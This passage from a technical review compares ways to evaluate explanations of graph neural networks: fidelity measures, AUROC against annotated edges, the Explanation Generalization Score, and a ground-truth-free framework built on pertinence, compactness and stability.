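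They argue that distribution shift distorts fidelity, especially Fid+, which runs the GNN on what is left after removing the explanation, a kind of graph its encoder was not trained on. Fid- is distorted less because a self-explaining GNN trains on its own explanations. They also argue that Fid- favours redundant explanations. Before the correction, the GAT's edge scores on Mutagenicity averaged 0.89 out of 1, so its "explanation" was nearly the whole molecule and the prediction unsurprisingly stayed the same.

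The point about redundancy is convincing because the correction is meant to remove edges, and Fid- can penalize that. The case for AUROC depends on the models using the annotated edges. Tai and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their earlier study, which checked that the annotations match the reasoning of self-explaining GNNs. But Azzolin and colleagues' proof covers three of the four models that Tai and colleagues tested, so the extractor could in principle mark the right edges while the answer reaches the classifier by another route. Tai and colleagues sensibly chose η by validation accuracy rather than AUROC, which avoids tuning the method on the measure used to evaluate it.

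Researchers who prefer fidelity do so because real data lack oracle edges, which is the reason Tan and colleagues give for PN and PS. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) argues that an oracle would be the wrong standard even if one existed, because a model may have learned patterns that differ from what people expect. However, fidelity measures can only infer the model's reasoning from altered graphs or a retrained model. *GInX-Eval* found that rankings of explainers change after retraining, so the method of inference can matter.

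### Judging explanations by generalization

Two proposals from 2026 try to do without either standard. Zhang and colleagues judge an explainer by whether its explanations help a new GNN cope with unfamiliar data. Their reasoning is that the true cause of a label stays the same when other properties of the graphs change, so a GNN that concentrates on the cause should generalize better. The Explanation Generalization Score (EGS) works as follows:

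1. Split a dataset into four groups by a property such as molecular weight, train a GNN on one group and explain its predictions.
2. Find the connected pattern that appears most often among the nodes the explainer marks as important.
3. Mark every match of this pattern in the positive graphs, and train a new GNN with a penalty on its gradients at all unmarked nodes, so that it learns to ignore them.
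4. Measure how much the new GNN's balanced accuracy on the other groups improves on that of an unguided GNN, as a percentage.

If balanced accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.735, a relative gain of 5%, EGS is 5. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models across four architectures, eight explainers and four datasets. They first checked the premise by guiding a GAT with the correct explanations. EGS was positive in all 32 main comparisons, ranging from 0.01 to 10.58.

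Those scores are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest EGS across the remaining groups. If guidance did nothing and three differences varied at random around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times in eight. The chance of 32 positive results would then be only about 1%, so guidance with correct explanations probably does help a GAT. Guidance helped other architectures less, and a GIN did worse with it on two of the four groups of one molecular dataset.

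The explainers were harder to tell apart. On MUTAG, most had positive scores well below those of the correct explanations. On a dataset with planted triangles, many scored exactly zero, for reasons that had little to do with their quality. The most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which matches almost everywhere in a graph. Every node then counted as important, so the penalty had nothing to act on and the new GNN was the same as the unguided one.

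EGS avoids oracle edges and damaged graphs, but it tests explanations against the data rather than the GNN being explained. An explainer that correctly reveals a GNN's reliance on a shortcut would mislead the new GNN and get a low score. The score also reduces all of an explainer's output to one pattern of nodes, so it can't be used to grade a single explanation or a ranking of edges.

### A framework without ground truth

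Nerini and colleagues keep the focus on the model. Their framework has four measures, which they compute separately for edges and for node features. For edges, they are:

- Effective compactness is the number of top-ranked edges that must go before the prediction changes, up to a limit of 100. Lower is better.
- Pertinence compares the removal curve up to that point with curves for random rankings. It is the share of steps at which the explainer's curve is lower.
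- Stability compares the scores from repeated runs on the same input. It is 1 if they are identical.
- Time is how long the explainer takes.

Suppose removing three edges in the explainer's order lowers the predicted class's probability to 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, while removing three in a random order lowers it to 0.94, 0.90 and 0.35. The explainer's order gives the lower probability at two of the three steps, so its pertinence against that random order is 0.67. The full score averages over up to 100 random orders.

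They tested eight explainers on ten tasks involving nodes and edges, with two-layer GCNs and GATs, and generated about two million explanations. The table gives the average edge scores for node classification.

| Explainer | Pertinence | Effective compactness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| Deconvolution | 0.84 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
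| Guided backpropagation | 0.84 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
| LRP | 0.75 | 43.1 | 1.00 |
| Saliency maps | 0.68 | 42.1 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 42.8 | 0.96 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61.4 | 0.86 |

Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient, which multiplies each input by its gradient, because it comes close to integrated gradients and usually takes a small fraction of the time. The differences in compactness are small compared with their standard deviations of 22 to 29 edges, so the comparison depends mostly on pertinence.

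Pertinence has the random baseline that fidelity scores often lack, but it counts only how often the explainer beats random, not by how much. A ranking that beats random by 0.01 at every step gets the same score as one that beats it by 0.50. Ties count as losses, so a ranking no better than random can score below 0.5, and GraphMask, which scores 0.43, isn't necessarily worse than random.

Any method without randomness gets a stability score of 1.00, even if it ignores the model. The score can also be high when the ranking changes between runs. If two edges score 0.6 and 0.5 in one run and 0.5 and 0.6 in the next, their order reverses, but the formula gives 0.91. GNNExplainer's 0.96 is therefore compatible with the large changes in its top-ranked edges that Zhao and colleagues found on Tree-Grid.

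The framework still has the problems of edge removal, because compactness and pertinence both come from a removal curve, and a random baseline only partly corrects for distribution shift. Nerini and colleagues also tested a narrow selection of explainers, because they required an open-source licence and support for every type of task, which excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Their own library is proprietary, so others cannot easily rerun the benchmark.

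The two proposals disagree about Input×Gradient. Nerini and colleagues recommend it as the default in their framework, but in Zhang and colleagues' test on MUTAG it made the new GNN generalize worse than the unguided one in two of the four groups. The tasks and models differ, and the MUTAG test used patterns of nodes instead of edge scores. But even on the same model, both results could be right, because a method can accurately describe what a GNN relies on when the GNN relies on something that doesn't generalize.
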